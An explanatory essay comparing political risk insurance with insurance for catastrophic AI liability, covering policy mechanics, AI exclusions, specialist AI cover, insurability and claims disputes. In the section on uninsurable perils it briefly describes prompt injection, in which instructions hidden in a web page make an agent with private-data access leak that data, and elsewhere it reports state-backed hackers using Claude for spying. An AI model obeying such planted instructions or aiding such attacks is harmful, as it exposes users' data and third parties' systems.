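# What political risk insurance teaches about underwriting catastrophic AI liability

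## What is political risk insurance, and why compare it with insurance for AI catastrophes?

Political risk insurance pays investors, lenders and traders for losses caused by government actions or political violence. Companies buy it mainly for projects in developing countries, where a new president may seize a factory, a central bank may stop money from leaving the country, or a civil war may reach the site. Ordinary property policies usually exclude such losses. Public agencies and private insurers have sold this insurance for decades, even though they have few past claims to learn from and a single coup or war can cause many claims at once.

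Insurers now face a similar question about artificial intelligence. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could one day owe enormous damages to people its systems harm. Should anyone underwrite that liability, meaning agree to carry it for a price and on stated terms, and if so, how? People who work on this question usually look to insurance for nuclear power, terrorism or cyber attacks as a model. Political risk insurance is a less familiar candidate, and it is easiest to understand by following a single buyer.

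### A mine owner buys a policy

A hypothetical American company plans to put $100 million of its own money into a phosphate mine abroad. It will sell part of the output to the host country's state-owned fertiliser company, which pays in local currency. The American company goes to a broker for political risk insurance, and the broker has to bring several insurers together because one insurer can seldom cover the whole policy. Settling the details takes several months, according to Global Finance's *Political Risk Insurance, Revisited*, a magazine survey of the market in 2025. The underwriters assess the host country and the countries it depends on. They also ask about the industry, the owner's experience, the financing and the mine's security, according to Hobern and Newton's *Political risk insurance* (2017), a primer for the actuarial firm Milliman.

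The limit is the most that the insurers will pay. Here they cover 90% of the investment, so the limit is $90 million. The owner would bear the other $10 million of a total loss, and that share is called its retention. DFC's *Political Risk Insurance* (2024), a set of slides from the US government's development finance agency, gives this 90:10 split as the agency's rule for equity (an ownership stake), while lenders can insure a whole loan. The yearly price is the premium. Gayle Jacobs of the broker Marsh told Global Finance that it is generally 1% of the limit, or $900,000 a year for the mine. The price varies a good deal with the country and the project. Hansen (2001), in *And then I woke up!*, a lawyer's guide to the market, put a bundle of the traditional coverages at 1% to 2.5%.

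The policy lists the perils, or causes of loss, that the insurers cover. Suppose the owner has insured against all the usual ones and they occur one at a time.

In the second year the country runs short of dollars, and its central bank stops exchanging local money, so the mine's owner can't convert its profits into dollars. The owner has cover for currency inconvertibility, so it gives the insurers its local money and receives dollars outside the country. It would get nothing if the local currency lost half its value but could still be exchanged. Investors noticed that gap during the Asian crisis of 1997, when currencies fell sharply in Thailand and Indonesia but, as Hansen recalls, investors could still convert them.

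In the fourth year, rebels blow up the mine's conveyor and the public power line that feeds it. This is political violence, so the insurers pay to repair or replace the conveyor. They also pay for weeks of lost sales only if the owner bought cover for lost business income. DFC offers this cover, which can include income lost because of damage to infrastructure the investor does not own, such as the power line.

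Then the state fertiliser company stops paying its bills, which is a breach of contract. Before claiming on the insurance, the owner must normally take the dispute to arbitration, a private tribunal that the contract provides for. The insurers pay only if the government refuses to take part, obstructs the proceedings or ignores the award. OPIC, the agency that DFC replaced, paid $237 million after Indonesia tried to frustrate an arbitration with the energy company CalEnergy. As of 2001, that was the largest claim in OPIC's history. Banks that lend directly to governments can buy cover against non-payment, which is faster because DFC doesn't require an arbitration award.

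Finally, a new president cancels the mining licence and hands the mine to a state company. This is expropriation, which Hobern and Newton describe as usually a total loss. It can also happen gradually, through a series of smaller measures that insurers call creeping expropriation, but a tax rise that only lowers the mine's return does not count. Hansen's practical test is whether the investor is willing to give the insurers everything it owns in the project in exchange for the payment. The payment is based on book value, roughly what the investor put in. If phosphate prices had tripled and a buyer would have given $300 million for the mine the day before the seizure, the insurers would still pay $90 million. Such seizures are not especially rare. In August 2025 Guinea revoked a bauxite concession from a subsidiary of Emirates Global Aluminium and gave it to a new state company, and in late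 2024 Mexico seized a port and quarry from the US firm Vulcan Materials.

After paying the owner, the insurer takes over the owner's claim against the government, a right known as subrogation. DFC reports that it has recovered nearly everything it has paid out.

In all four episodes the policyholder itself suffered the loss, so the policy was first-party cover. If the mine's waste dam had burst and flooded a village, the owner would have owed the villagers money and needed third-party cover, or liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to others. Political risk insurance is almost entirely first-party cover, while the AI losses discussed below are third-party losses.

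### Premiums, capital and reinsurance

An insurer cannot rely on its yearly premiums to cover claims in this business. Suppose an insurer has sold fifty policies like the mine owner's, each with a $90 million limit, a $900,000 premium and a 1-in-200 chance of a total loss in any year. (The chance is invented, and real underwriters have no firm figure for it.) The insurer collects $45 million a year and expects to pay 50 × 0.005 × $90 million, or $22.5 million, in claims, so the business looks very profitable. If the risks are independent, it pays no claims in about 78% of years (0.995^50 ≈ 0.78). But one claim costs two years of premiums, and if five of the mines are in one country and a coup takes them all, the insurer owes $450 million, or ten years of premiums.

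An insurer's capital is the money it must hold so that it can pay in such a year. Hobern and Newton observe that most political risk insurers make a profit in most years, and they warn against withdrawing those profits during quiet periods. Insurers can also pass on part of the risk by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. Some political risk insurers reinsure only the middle of their exposure, because they find cover for smaller losses too expensive and cover for the largest losses unnecessary.

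MIGA, the World Bank Group's political risk insurer, passes most of its exposure to reinsurers. At the end of September 2026, its gross exposure, the total it had promised, was $42.9 billion, and its net exposure, after reinsurance, was $12.3 billion, according to the World Bank's *Financial Results*. Member governments have paid in just $366 million of capital since the agency's founding, according to the World Bank's *Noteworthy in Fiscal 2026*.

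### Who sells the cover, and how much of it

Modern political risk insurance began as an American government programme. After the Second World War the United States wanted private investment to follow its Marshall Plan aid into western Europe, but investors feared they would never get their profits out. Congress therefore authorised guaranties against currency inconvertibility in 1948. It added confiscation and expropriation in 1950, and the government began offering that cover in mid-1951, according to Rand's *Investment Guaranty Program*, an official memorandum from the following years. The programme could operate only in countries whose governments had given the United States certain assurances. Seventeen countries had done so for convertibility, and fifteen of those had also done so for expropriation. Time magazine reported that expropriation cover cost 1% of the amount involved per year.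 That is also the usual price today, perhaps because underwriters have had little information since then on which to base a different one.

Various foreign aid agencies ran the programme until President Nixon signed a law in 1969 that created OPIC, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation. It opened in 1971, according to the Heritage Foundation's critical history, *The Overseas Private Investment Corporation*. Private insurers entered the market in the early 1970s, according to *Political Risk Insurance* (2025), an overview from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where syndicates of backers share risks, led the private side together with the American insurer AIG. Many other companies followed in the mid-1990s.

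Hansen writes that the newcomers, who had no useful statistics on seizures and wars, modelled their policies on OPIC's as closely as they could in the hope of reproducing its profits. MIGA, which the World Bank Group set up in 1988 to encourage investment in developing countries, also modelled its policies on OPIC's. It even adopted OPIC's exclusion of violence with student or labour motives, although only OPIC had a legal reason for it. By 1999 private insurers supplied 50% to 60% of the capacity for political risk cover on investments, according to an appendix in Moran's *International Political Risk Management*, a 2004 volume of papers by people in the industry.

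The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) has since replaced OPIC. OPIC could insure only a fixed set of perils, but the newer law lets DFC cover "any or all political risks", according to Project Finance NewsWire's *DFC replaces OPIC*. Public insurers still face constraints that private ones don't. Because they exist to promote investment or exports, they have generally insured new projects and left existing ones to the private market. Private insurers are usually quicker and more flexible, but a host government may hesitate to harm a publicly insured project for fear of offending Washington or the World Bank.

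DFC's policies can run longer than those usually sold in the private market. They generally last from 3 to 20 years and cover up to $1 billion a project, according to *From Debt Swaps to War Zones*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The agency fixes the premium rate for the whole term. In the private market, Hobern and Newton found that terms of five to seven years were normal and terms of more than ten were very unusual, while Global Finance found that three-year policies were common in 2025.

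No single figure measures the size of the market. Members of the Berne Union, the international association of export credit and investment insurers, wrote $34.5 billion of new political risk cover in 2025, 18.4% less than the year before (*Export Credit & Investment insurance*). Export credit agencies, the government bodies that support their own countries' exporters and investors, wrote $21.9 billion of it, and private insurers wrote $7.5 billion. These are sums insured. Premiums are far smaller, and Hobern and Newton put them at roughly $2 billion a year in 2017.

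Private capacity, however, has been growing. The broker Gallagher's *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2025) lists 31 insurers and syndicates in credit and political risk in 2010 and more than 75 in 2025. The 2026 edition reports that by March of that year the market could in theory insure a single contract with a government buyer or borrower for more than $4 billion. That figure is the sum of what every insurer says it could commit, and few deals would draw on all of them.

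### What a catastrophic AI loss would be

Catastrophic AI liability is legal responsibility for very large harm to third parties caused by an AI system. The threshold for "very large" is partly a matter of convention. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by some three dozen people from insurers, universities and AI companies, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) use the insurance industry's definition of a catastrophe, an improbable event that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They think private insurers could absorb losses up to the low tens of billions, with some strain. They call risks with direct losses of hundreds of billions or more "societal-scale", and expect governments to provide most of the cover for them. The report's lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in seeing such a market grow, which is a reason to discount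 the report's optimism about insurers somewhat. The report's scenarios are similar to those many AI researchers describe.

One of them is the collapse of critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents, systems that take instructions in plain language, make plans and act with little or no human supervision. Many agents that share an environment can fail together, because each reacts to the others and errors compound. Suppose dozens of electricity companies run agents built on the same model to balance supply and route repairs, and a defect makes the model misread one unusual kind of fault. When that fault occurs, every agent disconnects equipment to protect its own network. This shifts the load to neighbouring networks, whose agents do the same. Hospitals, factories and households lose power for weeks. They would sue the electricity companies, which are the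 deployers (businesses that use an AI model, usually one built by another company, in their own work), and very probably the frontier developer too.

In the other scenario, the system follows the instructions of someone who means harm. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held back a public release and gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could repair their systems first. A criminal group with a model that capable could shut down hospitals or payment systems in many countries at once. Anthropic had already reported a smaller case in November 2025, in which hackers backed by the Chinese state used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in spying campaigns against dozens of targets.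 Biological attacks are the graver worry, and many experts warn that AI could help terrorists make and release a pathogen. Trout and colleagues compare the potential harm to the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused direct health-related losses of more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. Liability law determines whether a developer would owe damages for an attack that someone else carried out, and an insurer would want to know the answer before setting a price.

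### Four resemblances

Political risk and catastrophic AI liability share some awkward features, including rare claims. The Center for Global Development counts 311 claims paid by OPIC and DFC between 1971 and 2024, or about six a year for an insurer active in more than 150 countries. AI catastrophes are improbable by the definition above, and the large scenarios have not happened.

Both kinds of loss are severe when they happen. An expropriation usually takes the whole investment, and an AI catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible is worth.

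Losses are also correlated, meaning they tend to happen together because they share a cause. In 2025 the Berne Union's members paid about $4.5 billion in political claims on investments and longer-term credit, of which about $3.1 billion concerned Russia. With AI, the shared cause would often be a model. Three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one provider's model could reach thousands of policyholders at once. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), such a failure passes some of the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable, because its timing is random and policyholders, who do not control the provider, cannot cause it by being careless. But the losses are not independent, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would exceed what any customer would plausibly pay.

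Finally, both kinds of insurers are short of data. Motomichi Ikawa, then head of MIGA, wrote in Moran's volume that investment insurance is "not an actuarial science". Hobern and Newton explain that this is because most policies are one-off contracts, so an insurer cannot set next year's price from a customer's past claims. For AI insurers, the systems they cover also keep changing. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices.

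Writers on AI insurance have mostly drawn their precedents from fields other than political risk. They cite nuclear power because its operators share liability, terrorism because governments backed coverage after the attacks of September 2001, and cyber insurance because it was long unclear what older policies covered. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), an article on insuring frontier AI developers against catastrophic liability, studies how insurers priced cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism risk, but not political risk. Most of the parallels between political risk and AI are therefore inferences from how political risk insurance works, and the evidence for them has to come from each field separately.

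## What cover can AI companies buy today, and where does it stop?

At the end of 2026, a business that uses AI can insure many of the ordinary losses its systems cause, usually for no more than $50 million. A frontier developer can buy more cover, but it could owe far more than its policies would pay. Neither can buy enough to pay for a catastrophe. Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from the general policies that most businesses hold.

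### AI exclusions

One of the electricity companies in the blackout scenario lets an AI agent disconnect equipment. Suppose the agent wrongly cuts the power to a cold store, the food spoils, and the owner sues. The electricity company has a general liability policy, the standard cover for injury to other people and damage to their property. Its wording is older than generative AI and doesn't mention AI, so the insurer will probably have to pay, although it never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent AI exposure.

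Insurers have faced this problem before. After the destructive NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, they found that they might have to pay for cyber attacks under policies written without such attacks in mind. Lloyd's of London then required its property policies to state clearly, by 2020, whether they covered or excluded cyber losses.

Many American insurers want the right to exclude AI risks from their policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In April, the news outlet The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Approval only gives an insurer the option to add the exclusion, usually when a customer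 renews, so these figures don't show how many policies now contain one. Growing litigation gives insurers a reason to want that option. The cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo Global, which sells AI insurance and so benefits when businesses worry about being sued.

The exclusions vary in breadth. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, issued wording that took effect on 1 January 2026 and removes claims "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for any use, deployment or development of AI. Under Berkley's wording, the electricity company would have to pay for the spoiled food itself, while under Verisk's, the company's lawyers could still argue that the loss arose from a faulty switch or a careless engineer. Some insurers of architects and engineers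 now exclude AI-generated drawings, specifications and code.

Many buyers may not notice the change. In February 2025 the Geneva Association, an international research body for the insurance industry, surveyed 600 businesses in six countries that already used generative AI and bought insurance. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI risks. They may well have been right at the time, since CSIS notes that people in the market generally read today's broad policies as covering AI. A firm could lose that cover at its next renewal without having known that it depended on the broad wording of its old policy.

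### Cover for businesses that use AI

A few insurers sell cover that expressly names AI, which the industry calls affirmative cover. The oldest product is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018. It backs the guarantees that AI companies give their customers. Suppose a software company sells banks a fraud detector and promises to compensate them if it catches less than 95% of fraudulent payments. If criminals change their methods and the detector's catch rate falls to 88%, the company owes the banks compensation, and Munich Re reimburses the company. Munich Re also insures an AI tool for screening mortgages, which it evaluated itself.

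Newer sellers offer liability insurance. Armilla, an agency that writes policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, launched its product in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. It advertises cover for errors by AI models and failures of AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Other products are narrower. Coalition, a cyber insurer, pays for the response when criminals use a deepfake (convincing fake video or audio of a real person). HSB, part of Munich Re, has sold AI liability cover to small businesses since March 2026.

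These specialist products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per insured, according to CSIS. That would easily pay for a cold store full of food, but it is less than the $90 million limit on the phosphate mine and a tiny fraction of the more than $4 billion that political risk insurers could in theory assemble for one contract with a government buyer.

### Which AI losses insurers say they cover

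*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* is the most detailed map of this market, with evidence current to May 2026. Leung and four colleagues listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss, mostly from catalogues that security specialists maintain. They compared these with 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older kinds of policy (such as cyber, crime and directors' liability) and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. They discussed disagreements and took the more cautious reading when they couldn't resolve them.

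Insurers had taken no public position in 969 cells. Of the other 461, the coders marked 243 (52.7%) as covered, 127 (27.5%) as silent and 91 (19.7%) as excluded. Leung and colleagues call the 52.7% an upper bound because the coders did not see the contracts. If a product page mentioned a peril such as hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, the coders counted it as covered. The percentages also don't reflect the size of payouts, so a policy that would pay $5 million counts the same as one that would pay $50 million.

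They sort AI losses into four tiers. The first contains perils that several insurers openly cover, including hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information and model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes after a model is trained). These losses are fairly small and mostly independent, so insurers can price them.

The second tier is silent exposure. It includes "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without permission, and attacks that run up a victim's computing bill. The third tier is excluded perils. Which perils are excluded depends more on the insurer's choice than on the nature of the risk, because one insurer often excludes what another covers.

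The fourth tier lies outside conventional private insurance and contains three different problems. The first is an agent that can read private data, receives material from untrusted sources and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page and make such an agent leak that data. The remedy is to remove one of the three abilities, and insurance is no substitute. The second is AI-washing, where a company lies to investors about its AI. Insurers have always refused to pay for deliberate lies. The third is that many policyholders depend on one underlying model. The researchers consider only this problem new, and they found no public product that covers the combined losses.

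Existing cover also matches actual incidents poorly. The team compared its list with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril. Some of the mismatch may come from the data, since fraud is more likely to enter a public record than software that slowly gets worse. But it suggests that insurers began with the losses they could most easily measure and define, roughly as the first private political risk insurers did when they copied OPIC's list of perils.

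### Cover for frontier developers

Developers try to leave much of the risk with their customers. The Geneva Association notes that suppliers of generative AI models usually add liability waivers, so the business that serves the public bears the liability. Several large suppliers promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output. But a waiver binds only the customer who agreed to it. The owner of the cold store signed nothing with the developer, so the owner can sue the developer directly.

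OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, according to CSIS. This is at least six times what the specialist products offer, but small compared with the claims developers already face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, to settle a copyright case that injured no one and was not a catastrophe. CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's own balance sheet, while Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it. Anthropic is also reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

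Anthropic described the limits of its own insurance in the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, before selling shares for the first time. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that in a catastrophic AI-related incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in ...", might have enough capacity to cover the harm. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports the company's warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Anthropic also disclosed that some of its indemnities, meaning promises to reimburse others for their losses, have no upper limit.

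Lawyers fill prospectuses with every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out. So the passage is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, but better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it. The warning also fits the estimate from Trout and colleagues that private insurers could absorb losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. A $5 billion incident would far exceed any cover that a developer is known to hold, but the industry could pay for it if insurers had agreed to share the loss. The industry could not pay for a $500 billion incident, even if every insurer were willing.

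### Is generative AI insurable at all?

Insurers often judge whether a risk is insurable using criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. In 2025, the Geneva Association applied nine of them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The Geneva Association on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
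| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | Typical losses are moderate and predictable | Single incidents can be costly, and past data are scarce |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce now, but there should be enough losses in the medium term |
| Information | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check systems, and the riskiest customers may be the keenest to buy |
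| Premium | The price covers the risk and customers will pay it | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps too far for small firms |
| Limits | The insurer can offer as much cover as customers need | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover does not conflict with social norms | Harmful or biased output may make policymakers wary |
| Law | The law permits the cover and makes liability clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

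Older AI systems, which do one narrow task such as classifying images, do much better on these tests. For generative AI, the Geneva Association singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information as problems. CSIS cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the outright failures. It also counts five other criteria under strain in its summary but six later. The Geneva Association's comments on frequency are fairly mild, and it calls its ratings subjective and open to debate, so the reasons in the table deserve more weight than any count of failures.

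CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental of these problems. An insurer usually can't see which models a customer runs, what they do or whether the promised safeguards exist. Some insurers have begun to ask. Beazley's underwriters, for example, now require applicants for cover to answer structured questions about AI governance.

Political risk would also do badly on Berliner's list. A government decides to seize a mine, so the loss isn't random the way lightning is. Claims are too rare to estimate their frequency firmly, and outsiders often can't know the host country's intentions. Insurers have sold the cover for decades anyway. This suggests that a risk can score poorly and still be insurable if the contracts solve the problems the list identifies.

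But the comparison doesn't hold for the maximum possible loss. The mine's owner can lose no more than the mine, so a $90 million limit pays for most of the worst case. Liability to third parties has no such natural ceiling. Suppose the electricity company's agent starts a regional blackout that costs other people $20 billion. A $50 million policy would cap the insurer's loss but pay for only 0.25% of the harm. Cover as large as OpenAI's would pay for 1.5%. The company responsible would have to pay the rest, and if it went bankrupt, the victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay.

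### The forecast of limits in the billions

Exclusions may be how a separate market for AI cover begins. Ordinary property policies exclude expropriation and war, which is one reason companies buy political risk insurance. Cyber insurance followed a similar path, with narrow exclusions in the late 1990s and a specialist market in the 2010s. If general policies stop covering AI, businesses that want cover will have to buy it separately, and insurers will have to price it.

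Demand seems strong. More than 90% of the firms in the Geneva Association's survey wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The association calls that willingness surprisingly high and advises caution. The firms that had suffered severe failures, or used generative AI most often, were the most interested. An insurer that attracted mainly those firms would lose money if it based its price on the average firm.

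Trout and colleagues make the most developed case for growth. They think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry builds eight things, which they call the AI insurance stack. For the electricity company, the underwriter would consult shared records of past AI incidents before offering cover, and use a catastrophe model to estimate how many of its customers one failure could hit. It would check the company against a common technical standard and test the agent directly. The contract would use terms that are standard across the market, and the price would depend partly on the test results. The insurer would then monitor the agent while the policy ran, investigate any failure, and use what it learned to improve the next policy.

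Insurers normally enter a new field by selling small limits, collecting claims data and raising the limits as their statistics improve. Trout and colleagues argue that this is too slow for AI, because the systems will have changed before the data become useful. Test results would replace the missing claims data. But the eight parts depend on each other and benefit everyone, so no single insurer has much reason to pay for the first one. For example, an insurer that funds a shared incident database helps its competitors as much as itself. The report cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, as a case where the industry solved this problem.

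AIUC, Trout's employer, has money at stake in this forecast. Some contributors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, which could also earn money from a larger market. Others come from Stanford, RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the report states that contributors need not agree with all of it. The forecast is only that such limits are achievable if the industry coordinates, not that they will appear.

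The timetable is also quick. Going from $50 million to even $1 billion in about four years would be a twentyfold increase, whereas CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. The number of insurers and syndicates in credit and political risk took fifteen years to somewhat more than double. Armilla and AIUC have each been selling AI liability cover for less than two years, and neither has published its claims experience. Governments could speed up the growth. The Chinese government has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses more available and affordable, and CSIS wants Washington to collect incident data and license independent bodies to verify AI systems.

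Even if the forecast came true, much of the cost of a catastrophe would fall outside the cover. The billions refer to cover for businesses that use AI agents, with several insurers each taking a layer. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses they cannot model, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. If a defect in one developer's model caused the blackout, that exclusion could leave the electricity company without cover. For losses on that scale, they propose separate arrangements, including a mutual insurer that frontier developers would own together, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

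## What event would the policy pay for?

If insurers agreed to offer a frontier developer billions of dollars of cover, they would still have to define the events that would make them pay. "An AI catastrophe" is too vague, just as "political trouble" would be for the owner of the phosphate mine, because the two sides could argue for years about whether one had happened. Political risk insurers have been turning similarly vague dangers into contract wording for decades, and their disputes show where the wording fails.

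### Named perils and proof

The definitions in a political risk policy can limit what it pays for. Garbowski and Gold (2014) warn in *Understanding Political Risk Coverage* that some definitions of "government" could mean only the central bank. Some policies also exclude a government's actions as a buyer, supplier or shareholder. Under such a policy, the mine's owner would struggle to claim for expropriation when the state fertiliser company stopped paying its bills.

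According to McGuireWoods, a law firm that represents policyholders, an owner who claims for expropriation generally has to prove that the government's conduct fit a named peril, caused the loss, and lasted through a waiting period. That period is typically 90 to 180 days, which excludes short disruptions, such as a governor closing a mine for a month. The firm argues that an owner who gets the mine back after the waiting period, say on day 200, can still claim for what it lost, though many owners assume they can't.

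The policy also needs a rule for how much it pays. The mine owner's policy pays book value, which the insurers can check against the accounts. Clifford Chance's *A Guide to Political Risk Insurance* (2024) explains that other policies pay a value both sides agree at the start, or the market value, which experts may have to assess. Assessing it is hard if the property is in a war zone and nobody can visit it.

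The owner must tell the insurers what it knows about the risk and obey local law. It may also have to report events that could lead to a loss, and some policies let insurers reject a claim solely because the report was late. Disputes usually go to private arbitration because the subject is politically sensitive, so outsiders seldom learn how arbitrators interpret a clause.

### A royalty rise

*Claims, Complexity, and a Changing World* (De Bono, 2026) includes a hard case from Ben Gibbons of the broker Miller. If a government raises royalties across its whole mining sector, it is unclear whether that is expropriation or ordinary policy.

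Suppose the phosphate mine sells $80 million of rock a year, costs $60 million to run and pays a 5% royalty on sales, or $4 million, which leaves a profit of $16 million. A new government raises the royalty to 20% for every phosphate mine in the country, so the owner now pays $16 million and keeps $4 million. The owner has lost three quarters of its profit but still owns and runs the mine, and the insurers would almost certainly refuse to pay. At 25% the profit is zero. At 30% the mine loses $4 million a year, and the owner would do better to abandon it.

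Would the insurers then owe $90 million? According to McGuireWoods, arbitrators have asked whether the government substantially deprived the investor of its investment, and how permanent the interference was. Most policies give little weight to the government's stated purpose. The owner would therefore point to its losses, and the insurers would reply that local mines pay the same rate and that the next government may cut it. If the higher rate applied only to foreign-owned mines, an owner that had bought cover for "selective discrimination" might have an easier claim under it.

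Creeping expropriation is also hard to date. Say the royalty stays at 20%, but a year later the customs office stops issuing export permits to the mine, and six months after that an inspector closes it for breaking a limit on dust pollution. If the mine did break the limit, the insurers can argue that the owner caused its own loss. If it did not, and the government wanted to force a new contract on the owner, the insurers should pay. They may still dispute when the expropriation began, because the date affects both the waiting period and the value of the mine. If the owner renewed its policy without mentioning the royalty rise, they may also try to cancel the cover for non-disclosure. The owner's best protection is to report every measure as it happens, however minor it looks.

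Gibbons thinks the policy wording is partly to blame. Today's policies are very similar to those of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the market, unlike the marine and energy markets, has not developed standard forms.

### How often insurers and policyholders disagree

The best public count of claims comes from a broker, BPL Global, whose *Perspectives on Political Risk Insurance* (2011) covers 322 claims that its clients made between 1983 and September 2011. Of the 296 settled by then, insurers paid 271 in full, and in 18 the policyholder accepted less than it had claimed. Insurers denied the other seven. Four of those went to arbitration, and the policyholder was paid in all four.

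That is less reassuring than it looks because most of the claims were simple. About 88% came from policies that pay when a borrower or buyer fails to pay, whatever the reason. The rest involved expropriation, political violence and similar perils, which BPL Global calls "pure" political risk.

| | Non-payment | Pure political risk |
|---|---|---|
| Settled claims | 259 | 37 |
| Paid in full | 244 (94%) | 27 (73%) |
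| Compromised | 10 (4%) | 8 (22%) |
| Denied at first | 5 (2%) | 2 (5%) |

A missed payment is easy to establish, but the two sides of a pure political claim can disagree about the cause and amount of the loss. The sample of 37 is small, and BPL Global sells these policies, so it has a reason to present the record favorably. McGuireWoods, which earns its fees from disputes, complains that some insurers drag out investigations of very large claims to force a discount. Both accounts could be true, since insurers have the most to gain from contesting the largest claims.

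### The aircraft stranded in Russia

The largest recent test of such wording came in aviation insurance, where "war risks" policies cover some of the same perils as political risk insurance, such as a government's detention of property. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western companies were leasing hundreds of aircraft to Russian airlines. After Western governments imposed sanctions, the companies terminated the leases, but the airlines kept most of the planes.

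The lessors' own insurance combined all-risks cover, for loss from any cause except a defined war risk, with war-risks cover, for war risks only. Each group of insurers therefore had a reason to attribute the loss to a cause the other group covered. The war-risks insurers argued that the Russian airlines had made a commercial decision to keep the planes, while the all-risks insurers argued that the Russian state had kept them. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, claimed $2.06 billion under its all-risks cover or, failing that, $1.2 billion under its capped war-risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *Global Insurers Fight London Court Battle Over Jets ‘Lost’ in Russia* (2024).

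The High Court trial in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* lasted five months, involved more than 50 barristers and concerned 147 aircraft, plus some engines, insured for over $4.5 billion. The judge, Butcher (2025), examined the evidence airline by airline. UTair tried to fly its planes to Jordan and then to Kazakhstan, but the authorities refused permission. Yakutia, which flies subsidised routes in Russia's far east, told a lessor's representative that its "hands are cuffed". Keeping the planes suited Yakutia well enough, but the judge held that the federal government had directed it to keep them. Nordwind, whose Turkish owner wanted to give everything back, returned 21 aircraft, two of them with some subterfuge.

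In June 2025 the judge ruled that the lessors had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the Russian government banned their export. Because the state had caused the loss, the war-risks insurers had to pay, and Western sanctions did not prevent payment.

The exact date mattered because war-risks insurers can withdraw cover for a country at short notice, and several did so in the days after the invasion. Some of those notices took effect on 8 March, two days before the export ban. Butcher still held the insurers liable under a principle lawyers call the "grip of the peril", because a message the aviation authority sent airlines on 5 March had already restrained the planes, and the ban followed from it in the ordinary course. One plane flew to Hong Kong on 9 March and left before its owner could have it seized, and the judge decided that it had been in the grip of the peril throughout. Another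 lessor, Genesis, faced a notice that took effect on 3 March, before the 5 March message. The judge rejected the insurers' argument that the lead insurer could make that change to the cover on its own.

AerCap won $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026). That was about half of its all-risks claim. With earlier settlements, the award brought AerCap's total recoveries to about $2.5 billion, compared with the $2.7 billion charge it took in 2022, according to Law Society Gazette's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case*.

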